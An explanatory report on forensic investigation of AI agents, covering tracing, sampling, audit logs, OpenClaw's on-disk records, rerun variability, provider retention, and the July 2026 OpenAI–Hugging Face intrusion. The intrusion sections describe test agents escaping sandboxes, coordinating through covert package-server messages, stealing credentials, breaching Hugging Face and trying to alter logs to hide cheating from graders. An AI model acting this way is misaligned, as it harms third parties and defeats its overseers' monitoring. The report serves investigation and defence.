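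This label means attribute names can change, which complicates searches of older records. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing tools that use version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the operator chooses the new one. A single trace can therefore contain both names, and a search for only one will miss part of the trace. Some tracing products use separate conventions, such as OpenInference, which an investigator has to translate first.

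### Where the tree breaks

A trace continues only if each program passes the trace ID to the next. According to Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, its software, which connects parts of an application, creates a new trace ID when a request arrives without one. If the gateway in the recruitment example dropped the ID, the mail server would still record its work, but under an ID that appears nowhere in the employer's records. The investigator would have to match the two sets of records by time, tool name and recipient, as they would without tracing.

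A tool server built with an official MCP toolkit that supports tracing may still not take part in a trace. Kludex (2026), a developer of the Python toolkit, added code that passes on the context and creates spans on both sides of a call, but the toolkit records these spans only after the server's developer installs and configures OpenTelemetry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby toolkit passes the three values to the server unchanged, and the developer must connect them to a tracing tool.

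The host's side can also require considerable work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. Its engineers have been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work.

Separate ownership creates a gap in the trace even when all the software works. The employer's programs send their spans to the employer's backend, while the background-check vendor's programs send theirs to a backend the vendor chose. Langfuse, a tracing product, describes separate traces as useful when different teams manage the client and the server, but they leave the employer's investigator with a span tree that ends at the gateway.

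The employer can still send the shared trace ID to the vendor and ask for everything recorded under it, which is far more precise than asking what happened on a Monday morning. W3C designed the flag in the fourth field partly for such cases. An outside service can record the requests its caller has marked, so that the caller can investigate them later. The vendor must still be willing to share what it finds. Its spans would probably show that the lookup succeeded and how long it took. They would not show the false entry about the college unless the vendor had chosen to record results.

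A trace ID also doesn't prove who sent a request. The `traceparent` value contains no signature, so any program that can call the mail server can copy a trace ID from elsewhere, and the mail company's backend would file the new spans under the old trace. A caller could also set the flags in the last field to `00`, and any server that follows them would leave the caller's requests out of its traces. W3C gives "trust and abuse" as one reason servers should treat flags as recommendations. Baggage has the same weakness, because a server can't tell from the baggage alone whether a user identifier is true. A careful operator would therefore record the authenticated account beside the trace ID and use the account to identify the caller.

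Traces also expire, often after days or weeks, and each company sets its own retention period. Suppose the employer keeps traces for 30 days and the mail company for seven. If someone complains in the second week after the incident, the employer's part of the tree would still exist, but the mail company's would be gone. If the employer stored the messages separately, their text could also be deleted before the spans that link to it.

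### Sampling

Many operators record only a sample of their traces. W3C notes that recording every request becomes prohibitively expensive under heavy load, and that there is no consensus on the best way to choose which ones to keep. The way the programs coordinate their choices matters a great deal to an investigator.

Suppose the host, the gateway, the mail tool server and the mail system each keep 10% of traces. If each samples independently, the chance that all four keep a given trace is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. If the host samples and the others follow its flag, the chance is 0.1. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs of the agent.

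| What remains of the run | Each program decides alone | All follow the host |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 1 | 1,000 |
| A fragment | 3,438 | 0 |
| Nothing | 6,561 | 9,000 |

Each program stores the same share of its spans under both arrangements, so coordination produces a thousand times as many complete traces without extra storage. The fragments in the middle column still have some value, because a single span from the mail system would confirm that a letter went out, even if nothing connected it to the agent.

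Under coordinated sampling, the employer would still have a 90% chance of finding no trace of Monday's run. A host that started a new trace for every letter would probably keep about four of the 40. Those four might be enough to reveal a common fault, but there would still be only a 10% chance that the trace for the letter to the applicant who complained on Thursday was kept.

Operators can also wait until a request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace, and then keep the traces of requests that failed or took unusually long. This works well for ordinary faults, but it would do little in the recruitment case, where there were no errors to detect. The vendor returned a result, the model produced tool calls and the mail system delivered the letters, all as normal.

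A better rule would keep every trace in which the agent called `send_mail` or changed an applicant's status. The host cannot apply this rule when the recruiter types the instruction, because nobody yet knows which tools the agent will use. The programs would have to either hold their spans until the run ended or record every run of an agent with access to such tools.

### The case for keeping less

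Operators have good reasons to sample runs and to leave content out. An engineer doesn't need every run to find out why an agent has become slow, because a sample of one in ten reliably shows typical delays at a tenth of the storage cost.

Content takes up much more space than the other attributes, and agent traces repeat it. The conventions define the recorded input as the chat history that the model received, and a host usually sends that history again with each call. If the host calls the model once for each of the 40 letters and once more at the end, the second call contains the first letter, the third contains the first two, and so on, so the recorded inputs would contain 820 copies of letters in total. Holloran adds that prompts can exceed the size limits of many backends.

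All of those copies would hold personal data about rejected applicants. Holloran suspects that a company's tracing vendor has looser access controls than its database. This seems a fair concern, because engineers across a company use traces to fix everyday faults. Tool arguments can also contain passwords, access tokens or handles that still work, so an employer that recorded everything to prepare for an incident could cause a security breach.

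One reply is that these objections concern performance traces, and a company should keep its audit log separately. An OpenTelemetry contributor, mlenkeit (2024), proposed an audit logging project with stronger guarantees that entries arrive complete and unaltered. ApeiroRA's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry*, a prototype from the same effort, tests how log messages travel through several systems. The project suggests that ordinary OpenTelemetry installations do not yet offer what auditors need.

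A tracing tool can drop some spans when a system is overloaded, since a few missing measurements rarely matter. An audit log should delay an entry or store it twice rather than lose it, and each entry needs a unique number so that nobody counts a duplicate as a second event. The log should also be kept longer than the traces, and fewer people should be able to read it.

There is a strong case for logging actions separately, because the log needs little data. The employer would need one short entry for each of the 40 letters, with the time, the tool, the applicant's number, the recruiter's account and the trace ID. An investigator could use the trace ID to find the detailed trace if it still existed, and would still have the other details in the entry if it did not.

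The model's input is harder to handle because it is as large and as personal in an audit log as in a trace. The employer could store the full text only for runs that reject an applicant or contact somebody outside the company, and keep one copy of the history instead of repeating it for every call. That would have preserved the vendor's answer in the recruitment case, but only if somebody had decided before Monday that a rejection letter was important enough to record.

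## OpenClaw: what an agent's own computer records and what only the model company holds

Tracing works only if somebody sets it up before the incident. Usually nobody has done this on a personal computer, so an investigator must rely on the files that the agent's software writes for its own use. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, catalogued the files left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. The disk held a detailed record of the agent's actions but not the complete text that the model received. For some models, it held only a summary of the reasoning.

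Users run OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented server and message it through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. It can send email, control a browser, edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). OpenClaw is a host and works with models from companies such as Google or Anthropic.

### Comparing the disk before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where the program stores data. They then installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine and performed one action at a time. They set up the agent, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events, and had it start subagents (helpers that take over part of a task). After each action, they saved an image of the whole disk.

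A script compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that was new, missing or renamed, or whose content or timestamp had changed. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity and opened the remaining files. They knew what they had typed, so they could check each file's contents against it. An investigator can use the resulting catalogue to decide where to look on a real machine, which has no earlier image for comparison.

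The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert left out working memory and network traffic, and they did not test how long the traces survive in daily use. OpenClaw's code was changing quickly, so some file locations may be out of date.

### What the disk contained

Almost everything was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw`. The richest files were the session transcripts. Each entry includes its own identifier and the previous entry's, so an investigator can put the entries in order without relying on timestamps. The transcripts record each tool call with its arguments and a call identifier, and each result with the same identifier, the output, the time and an error flag.

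OpenClaw keeps the transcript of a deleted session. It removes the session from its index and adds `.deleted` and the time to the transcript's file name, so an investigator who checks only the index would miss the transcript.

The program's running logs are much less durable. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours, so an owner who restarts the agent to see whether a fault persists may destroy evidence. While the logs exist, an investigator can use them to check the transcript, because they repeat the identifiers of tool calls. A call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has altered the transcript. The agent can run commands on the computer that holds both records, so unless the owner confines those commands, an intruder who controls the agent could alter both.

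Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups, and a single transcript can contribute to several of them.

| Group | What it helps to establish | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent arrived at an action | Reasoning text or summaries, changes of model during a session |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings and their backups, files describing its role, account keys |
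| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Daily memory notes, a profile of the user, a search index |
| Communication | Who exchanged what with it, and through which app | Messages, attachments, app settings |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, history of scheduled tasks, list of subagents |

### Which questions the traces answered

The traces gave the strongest evidence of who asked for something and what the agent then did. A Telegram message in the transcript includes the sender's name, account number and the time. An investigator can often follow the entries from that message through the model's reasoning to a tool call. The history of scheduled tasks shows actions that no user message directly preceded.

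A subagent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from a user even when the main agent wrote them, so an investigator who read only that file could blame the wrong party. Other records link the subagent to the main agent, but OpenClaw may remove one of them, the list of subagents, after an hour.

The transcript also contains more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the reasoning or the tool calls. A warning in the transcript therefore does not prove that the user knew about the problem.

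It was harder to establish what the agent had been able to do. Dated backups show roughly which settings were in force. The session index may name the available tools, but it does not keep the full descriptions the model received. Some log entries also list the tools, but they do not identify the session, so an investigator has to match them to a session by time. *FALC* (2026), a later model of AI forensics that draws on the OpenClaw study, separates evidence that a tool existed from evidence that the agent used it, and only evidence of use places an action in the incident.

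The most important unanswered question was what text the model received. OpenClaw assembles this text from instructions, memory files and the conversation, but does not save it. Gruber and Hilgert could recover part of it because the transcript records a memory file's content when the agent reads or edits the file. The transcript does not record changes the user makes to the file in a text editor. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older conversation with a summary, and a transcript entry marks where it did so.

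Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate, a step they describe as interpretation. If the recruitment host kept the same files as OpenClaw, the transcript would show that the recruiter had asked for the letters and that the vendor had returned "invalid". It would not contain the full assembled text that the model received with that result in it.

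### The check against AutoGen and ChatGPT

Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the five groups fit other systems by sorting the findings of two earlier studies into them. Walker and colleagues had examined AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, and Dragonas and colleagues the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific trace from both studies fitted one of the groups.

The groups for reasoning and actions were almost empty for the ChatGPT app, as expected for a chat program that runs no tools on the phone. They were also empty for AutoGen, which does run agents. Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning or structured records of actions, and AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging. An empty group can therefore mean that a system leaves no such evidence or that nobody looked for it.

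This is a weak test of the scheme, since categories this broad would cover most things a computer can store. Gruber and Hilgert call it preliminary and want hands-on studies of more agents. The scheme is more convincing as a checklist, because it would have prompted the AutoGen investigators to look for the two kinds of evidence they left out.

### Why a second run does not prove what happened in the first

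Rerunning OpenClaw with the same input, as engineers often do to investigate a fault, may not reproduce what it did the first time. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control, and its behavior still varied between runs. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of things it checks periodically. An investigator whose own test produced a scheduled task, but who found none on the suspect's machine, could wrongly conclude that the suspect had never asked for a reminder.

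The paper gives three causes for the differences between runs. Models generate words partly at random, the assembled text changes as memory files change, and outside services return different answers at different times. The files that ordinary code produces, such as settings and stored credentials, were the same in every run.

Turning off random word choice does not guarantee that a second run will match the first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0, the setting meant to make the model always pick the likeliest next token (a word or part of one). The runs diverged at token 94, where the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to look through the source code in the other. It therefore made different tool calls, and only the second run solved the task.

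These differences can affect consequential actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents by giving them the same case repeatedly. With random sampling on, the agent using Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 groups of repeated runs of the same case, and in 28 of those groups the values it entered differed between runs. The medication differed in five groups and the dose in three. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so these rates may not apply to larger ones.

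A rerun is still informative if the investigator treats it as one of many possible outcomes. Suppose the recruitment model misreads "pending" as "invalid" in one run out of 20. The chance that ten reruns all miss the fault is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it would show that the model can make this mistake but wouldn't prove that it did so on Monday.

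*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies the responses. In the recruitment case, a live rerun would fetch the vendor's corrected entry, while a controlled replay could use Monday's results. But the model may make a call it did not make on Monday, so the tester needs a rule for calls that have no stored response. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not guarantee the same output.

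The tester can also replay the model's stored replies. *Chronicle* (2026) did this for six recorded failures and reproduced each one identically 20 times without calling a model. In the recruitment case, this method could show whether the host's code cuts off long results, but not whether the stored replies are genuine, because the replay takes them from the record in question. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recorder for agent runs that offers a similar replay, but it does not promise to reproduce calls to a remote model, and it treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

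### What each level of access can establish

How much an investigator can prove therefore depends on which original records they can obtain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their process model for AI investigations on this. They distinguish three levels of access and follow each through the collection, preservation, analysis and reporting of evidence.

| Level of access | Evidence within reach | What it can support |
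|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's weights, training data and configuration, as well as the records of its use | Findings about causes inside the model, such as corrupted training data |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Prompts, logs, tool calls, stored documents and settings, but not the model's internals | A sequence of events and a probable cause |
| Outside-only ("black-box") | Inputs, outputs and timing | A finding that the system behaves harmfully, usually without a cause |

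Their example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model company has full access and links the behaviour to corrupted examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm, which has partial access, finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured.

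The regulator starts with only the reported outputs. It builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence in these conclusions as high for the model company, medium for the firm and low for the regulator.

These ratings are based on argument, and nobody has yet tested the process on a set of real investigations. Even with full access, methods that trace an output to training examples are approximate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications of a cause. Full access to a model may also help little when the fault is elsewhere. In the recruitment case, the model's weights would not show that a clerk had confused two colleges.

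The levels describe what an investigator can obtain, so the same party can have different access in different cases. Outsiders gain access when a company opens its records, as OpenAI did for the research organisations METR and Redwood. The owner of an OpenClaw installation has partial access. The model company still holds its log of requests, the means to confirm which model answered, and any reasoning it did not return.

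### The exact model and its hidden reasoning

OpenClaw records the model's name and version, and any change during a session, but the model company supplies that name. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined several companies' public documents and found no documented way for an outsider to verify that the weights, standing instructions and safety filters behind a call matched those the company had evaluated. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers that refer to fixed versions of a model, which makes the name more precise, but the customer still has to trust that it is accurate.

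A model service can change even when its name stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers a service that keeps the label `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` while its configuration drifts. The company would regard it as the same model throughout, but a test in October might not be evidence of how it behaved in August.

Outsiders can use statistical tests to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests whether a model's one-token answers to trivial prompts can serve as a fingerprint. It cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. A fingerprint can reveal a substitution only on the day of the test, so an investigator needs one taken close to the incident.

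Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. In their example, a regulator has only the reported version names and learns that the company has already updated the model.

An investigator may have a copy of a model's hidden reasoning but be unable to read it. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model company returns. Some models return the full text, but Gruber and Hilgert note that current Claude and Gemini models return summaries along with encrypted data that represents the internal reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

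### How long the model companies keep requests

The model company's log could fill the largest gap in the records on an OpenClaw disk, because the company received the assembled text. The table shows how long companies ordinarily keep data from business customers and developers, based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud. Under zero retention, a company normally stores no prompts or replies.

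| Service | Ordinary retention | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; some features keep data until the customer deletes it | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days; up to two years for content that breaches usage policies | With Anthropic's approval, but normally not for its most capable models |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | By request |
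| Google Cloud's agent platform | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; all prompts and replies for up to 30 days with models it classes as "Advanced AI" | Customer must avoid features that store data; may be unavailable for "Advanced AI" |

The entry for zero retention on the Gemini API is based on *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, a thread on Google's developer forum where customers ask for approval.

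Anthropic's pages are not fully consistent. The one cited above specifies deletion within 30 days, while *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversations by default, except with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model families. An investigator therefore can't count on conversations with an older Claude model being kept for 30 days. For the newer families, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention since 9 June 2026, although some customers have a temporary exemption.

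Whether the text is kept depends as much on the route to the model as on the company that made it. If the recruitment host called Gemini directly, Google would still have the text when an applicant complained after five weeks. If it called Gemini through Google Cloud, Google might never have stored the text, because there it logs prompts only when an automated filter finds something suspicious. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt even from that logging by default. OpenAI's models are also available through Google Cloud, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that a customer's zero-retention approval from OpenAI does not carry over.

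Customers can keep their own copy. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from Google's abuse records. Google turns on this logging by default for standard Gemini API calls in paid projects created since 26 October 2026, and keeps the logs for up to 55 days. The equivalent feature on Google Cloud is off until the customer enables it.

Providers keep some records even under zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters, and Google Cloud keeps token counts and response times for the OpenAI models it offers. These records could help show that a call took place, but not what it contained. Zero retention also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic's connector for MCP servers follows Anthropic's standard retention rules, and OpenAI notes that data sent to an MCP server is subject to the policies of that server's operator.

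OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, if it gives them written notice first. It may then keep and read content that its filters flag. Forty polite rejection letters would probably not trigger such a filter at any of the companies.

Even when a log exists, the customer's investigator may not be able to use it. Google uses its abuse records for the Gemini API only to enforce its policies. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open content retained under its compulsory 30-day rule, and only in specific circumstances, such as after a safety flag. An employer that wants to know why its agent rejected 40 applicants should ask immediately, but it has no guarantee of an answer. Laws such as the EU AI Act set separate minimum retention periods for some logs.

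### The privacy case for early deletion

A model company can't leak or misuse text it no longer has. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that the company's customers handle financial records, health data and confidential research, and that mandatory data retention can conflict with their duties to the people they serve. In the recruitment case, those people are 120 applicants who never chose to deal with a model company.

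Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports similar objections from more than 100 businesses. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

The companies justify retention as a way to detect misuse. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each request may look harmless, and the company can see the pattern only by examining them together.

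Anthropic and OpenAI are introducing systems intended to detect such patterns without showing their staff the text. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated systems scan them. Anthropic sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details.

A record held by the employer is more useful to the employer's investigator than a log at the model company that they may never see. It is worse for a rejected applicant or a regulator, who would have to get it from the employer, whose conduct is in dispute. The model company may also have no second copy to compare it with.

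How much early deletion hinders an investigation depends largely on whether the host saves the complete text of every request. If it does, the investigator mainly loses an independent copy. OpenClaw does not save this text, so once the model company deletes its log, the investigator can only approximate it from the transcript and the current memory files. OpenClaw could store each request on the user's own disk without giving any outside company more data, but an intruder on that computer would then have more to steal.

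## The Hugging Face intrusion: how two companies matched their records

An investigator who examines OpenClaw's files at least knows whose computer they came from. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a log of more than 17,000 actions by agents that had broken into its systems, but it did not know who ran them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had transcripts of their work but had not connected those transcripts with any break-in. The two companies found the link on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them.

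### The intrusion in outline

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. They worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory.

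The agents also used this package server to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. On 8 July they reached the internet through the server. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had exposed online. They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet, and used it as an outside base.

On 11 July the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It found that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym. It inferred that the agents wanted the solutions to the tests.

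### What each company held

| Holder | Records | What the records lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs, security signals, network records, and some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox | Who ran the agents, and which models they used |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with the models' reasoning, the package server's storage, security alerts | What Hugging Face had detected, and which credentials it had cancelled |
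| Outside services | Files that the agents stored there, and any access logs the operators kept | The purpose of the activity |

Hugging Face's most useful evidence came from a machine it did not own, the sandbox at Modal, from which it retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of how it analyzed them. Its analysts mapped the log entries to typed commands and to submissions to the test application, then matched these with Hugging Face's own logs, mainly from its API and its dataset-processing machines. This produced a sequence of about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

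noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The agents carried out 4,914 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July and 5,022 on the last two days. More than a quarter of the recovered actions therefore came before the day on which the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the platform logs alone would probably have contained few of them. As Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes, Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside its own systems lasted only about two and a half.

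The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face's later timeline covers only the actions it could recover. Its first statement had described the material as the full log of the attacker's actions. The agents also had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered the logs there. Hugging Face can check actions that reached its systems against its platform logs, but not those that stayed inside the sandbox. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so the total is not a measure of damage.

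### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze them. It first tried leading models that other companies host. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required sending these models large volumes of real attack commands, and the hosts' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable.

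Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials in it did not have to leave the company, though this was not the original reason for the choice. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to test such a model before they need it.

The analysis agents put the events in order, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real effects from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the longer technical account that Hugging Face published on 27 July, describes how the company used GLM-5.2 in the investigation.

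The agents had disguised much of the data they moved, so decoding was an important part of the work. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. The rest were also in the logs, but in a form the search could not read. An investigator can check decoded data fairly easily, because a wrong key produces nonsense. A model's judgement that an action was a decoy is harder to check.

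### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had transcripts that Hugging Face lacked, which recorded the models' reasoning as well as their actions. After the incident, OpenAI searched the transcripts of millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. The package server also held the agents' messages, first as files and later as folder names.

OpenAI had this evidence from two versions of the package server. It took the compromised server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. It then brought a rebuilt server online, where the agents created a new message board. On 20 July, OpenAI staff disabled 311 package server repositories that the agents had used for messages.

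An investigator also has to consider whether the agents could have changed the transcripts. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. It also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That finding covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed, but investigators have some independent evidence to check the transcripts against, in the server storage and Hugging Face's records.

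### From disclosure to discovery, 16 to 20 July

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, apparently one built on software for security research. It did not know which model was involved and wrongly suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The announcement gave no hostnames or account names that another company could look for in its own logs.

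On **Friday 17 July**, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's later written report gives the 17th. On either date, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

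**On Sunday 19 July** at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

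At this stage, nothing pointed to Hugging Face. The agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them used a different internal model. OpenAI states that these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but investigating them led the company to discover its part in that intrusion.

By Monday 20 July, the investigation had led to an earlier ExploitGym run that used a file on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file belonged to an account whose credentials had previously leaked. The agents had used this account from 9 to 13 July to store tools, data and more credentials.

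OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files in the account as well as remove them. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files, so they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled and replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also said that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

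Preserving the files mattered because they were the evidence that prompted the call to Hugging Face. A responder might reasonably have deleted them at once, since live credentials in public storage are dangerous.

### The identifiers that joined the cases

Three correlation identifiers connected the two investigations.

| Identifier | Where OpenAI had it | Where Hugging Face had it | What the match supports |
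|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Files preserved from the outside account | Credentials replaced during its response | The same secrets were involved in both cases |
| Name of the package server | Its own infrastructure | Its investigation of the intrusion | The intrusion had a connection with OpenAI's systems |
| Organization 1 account | The agents' storage area | Its investigation of the intrusion | Both investigations had found the same outside base |

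The matching credentials alone were weak evidence of a single incident. On 10 July an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where a different intruder could have found them too. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials came from a public source or from inside Hugging Face. Credentials taken from inside would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI concluded only that the match made a single incident possible, and treated the server name and the storage account as further support.

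The storage account has a similar weakness, because its login details had leaked and anyone might have used it. The server name is the most direct link to OpenAI, but only for someone who knew whose server it was. Together, the three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The server name might have connected the cases sooner if Hugging Face already had it on 17 July and had passed it to OpenAI, whose staff could have recognised it immediately. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or understood its significance. A victim also has reason to withhold such details early on, because an attacker could learn from them what the investigators know.

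Neither company reports a shared trace, and the relays the agents used to reach Hugging Face would not be expected to pass on a trace ID. The closest substitute was a message format the agents invented. According to noze, each message had a channel and a sequence number. Once decoded, the sequence numbers could help an investigator order the messages and notice missing ones, but they would not link a message to a particular OpenAI test run.

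The three matches established that the companies were investigating the same incident, but did not align the two chronologies event by event. The published accounts still differ on at least one point. The first command Hugging Face recovered that ran with administrator rights on the outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, as Dubach notes. OpenAI's event table lists the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34.

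Another entry in OpenAI's table fits Hugging Face's earlier time better. At 03:32 an agent posted instructions on the message board for gaining access to the application, which suggests agents were already working on it. OpenAI may have listed only what its own records confirmed, while Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox. The two accounts may also refer to different copies of the application. A shared trace ID would have shown which entries described the same command.

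### Why the trail did not lead straight to OpenAI

OpenAI's package server could not easily tell the agents apart. Until early July, many research workloads logged in with the same credential. This was the same problem as the two recruiters' shared mail account, but on a far larger scale. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but according to Willison, the agents returned to the server on 8 July through a part that required no login.

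METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later put the number of agents in the attack at about 700. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent". Hugging Face's records showed what happened on its machines, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show how many separate runs were behind the activity. Hugging Face also could not have used its own logs to confirm OpenAI's finding that the internal research model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

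The outside sandboxes were also short-lived. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that each new one started with a fresh identity and a random hostname, and the agents then downloaded their tools again. An investigator who searched for one hostname would therefore have found only a small part of the campaign. The methods, the message format and the outside accounts did recur.

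Those accounts and services belonged to other people. Requests from the outside sandbox led to a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint that anyone on the internet could use (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Hugging Face credentials similarly led to their rightful owners. The agents also passed commands through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a public web service, so an investigator would have needed help from several operators to trace the traffic to OpenAI.

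### The alerts that came before

OpenAI had several opportunities to recognise the behaviour before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders linked the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

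The agents' activity then overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI shut the server down, reported the flaw to the software's developer and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

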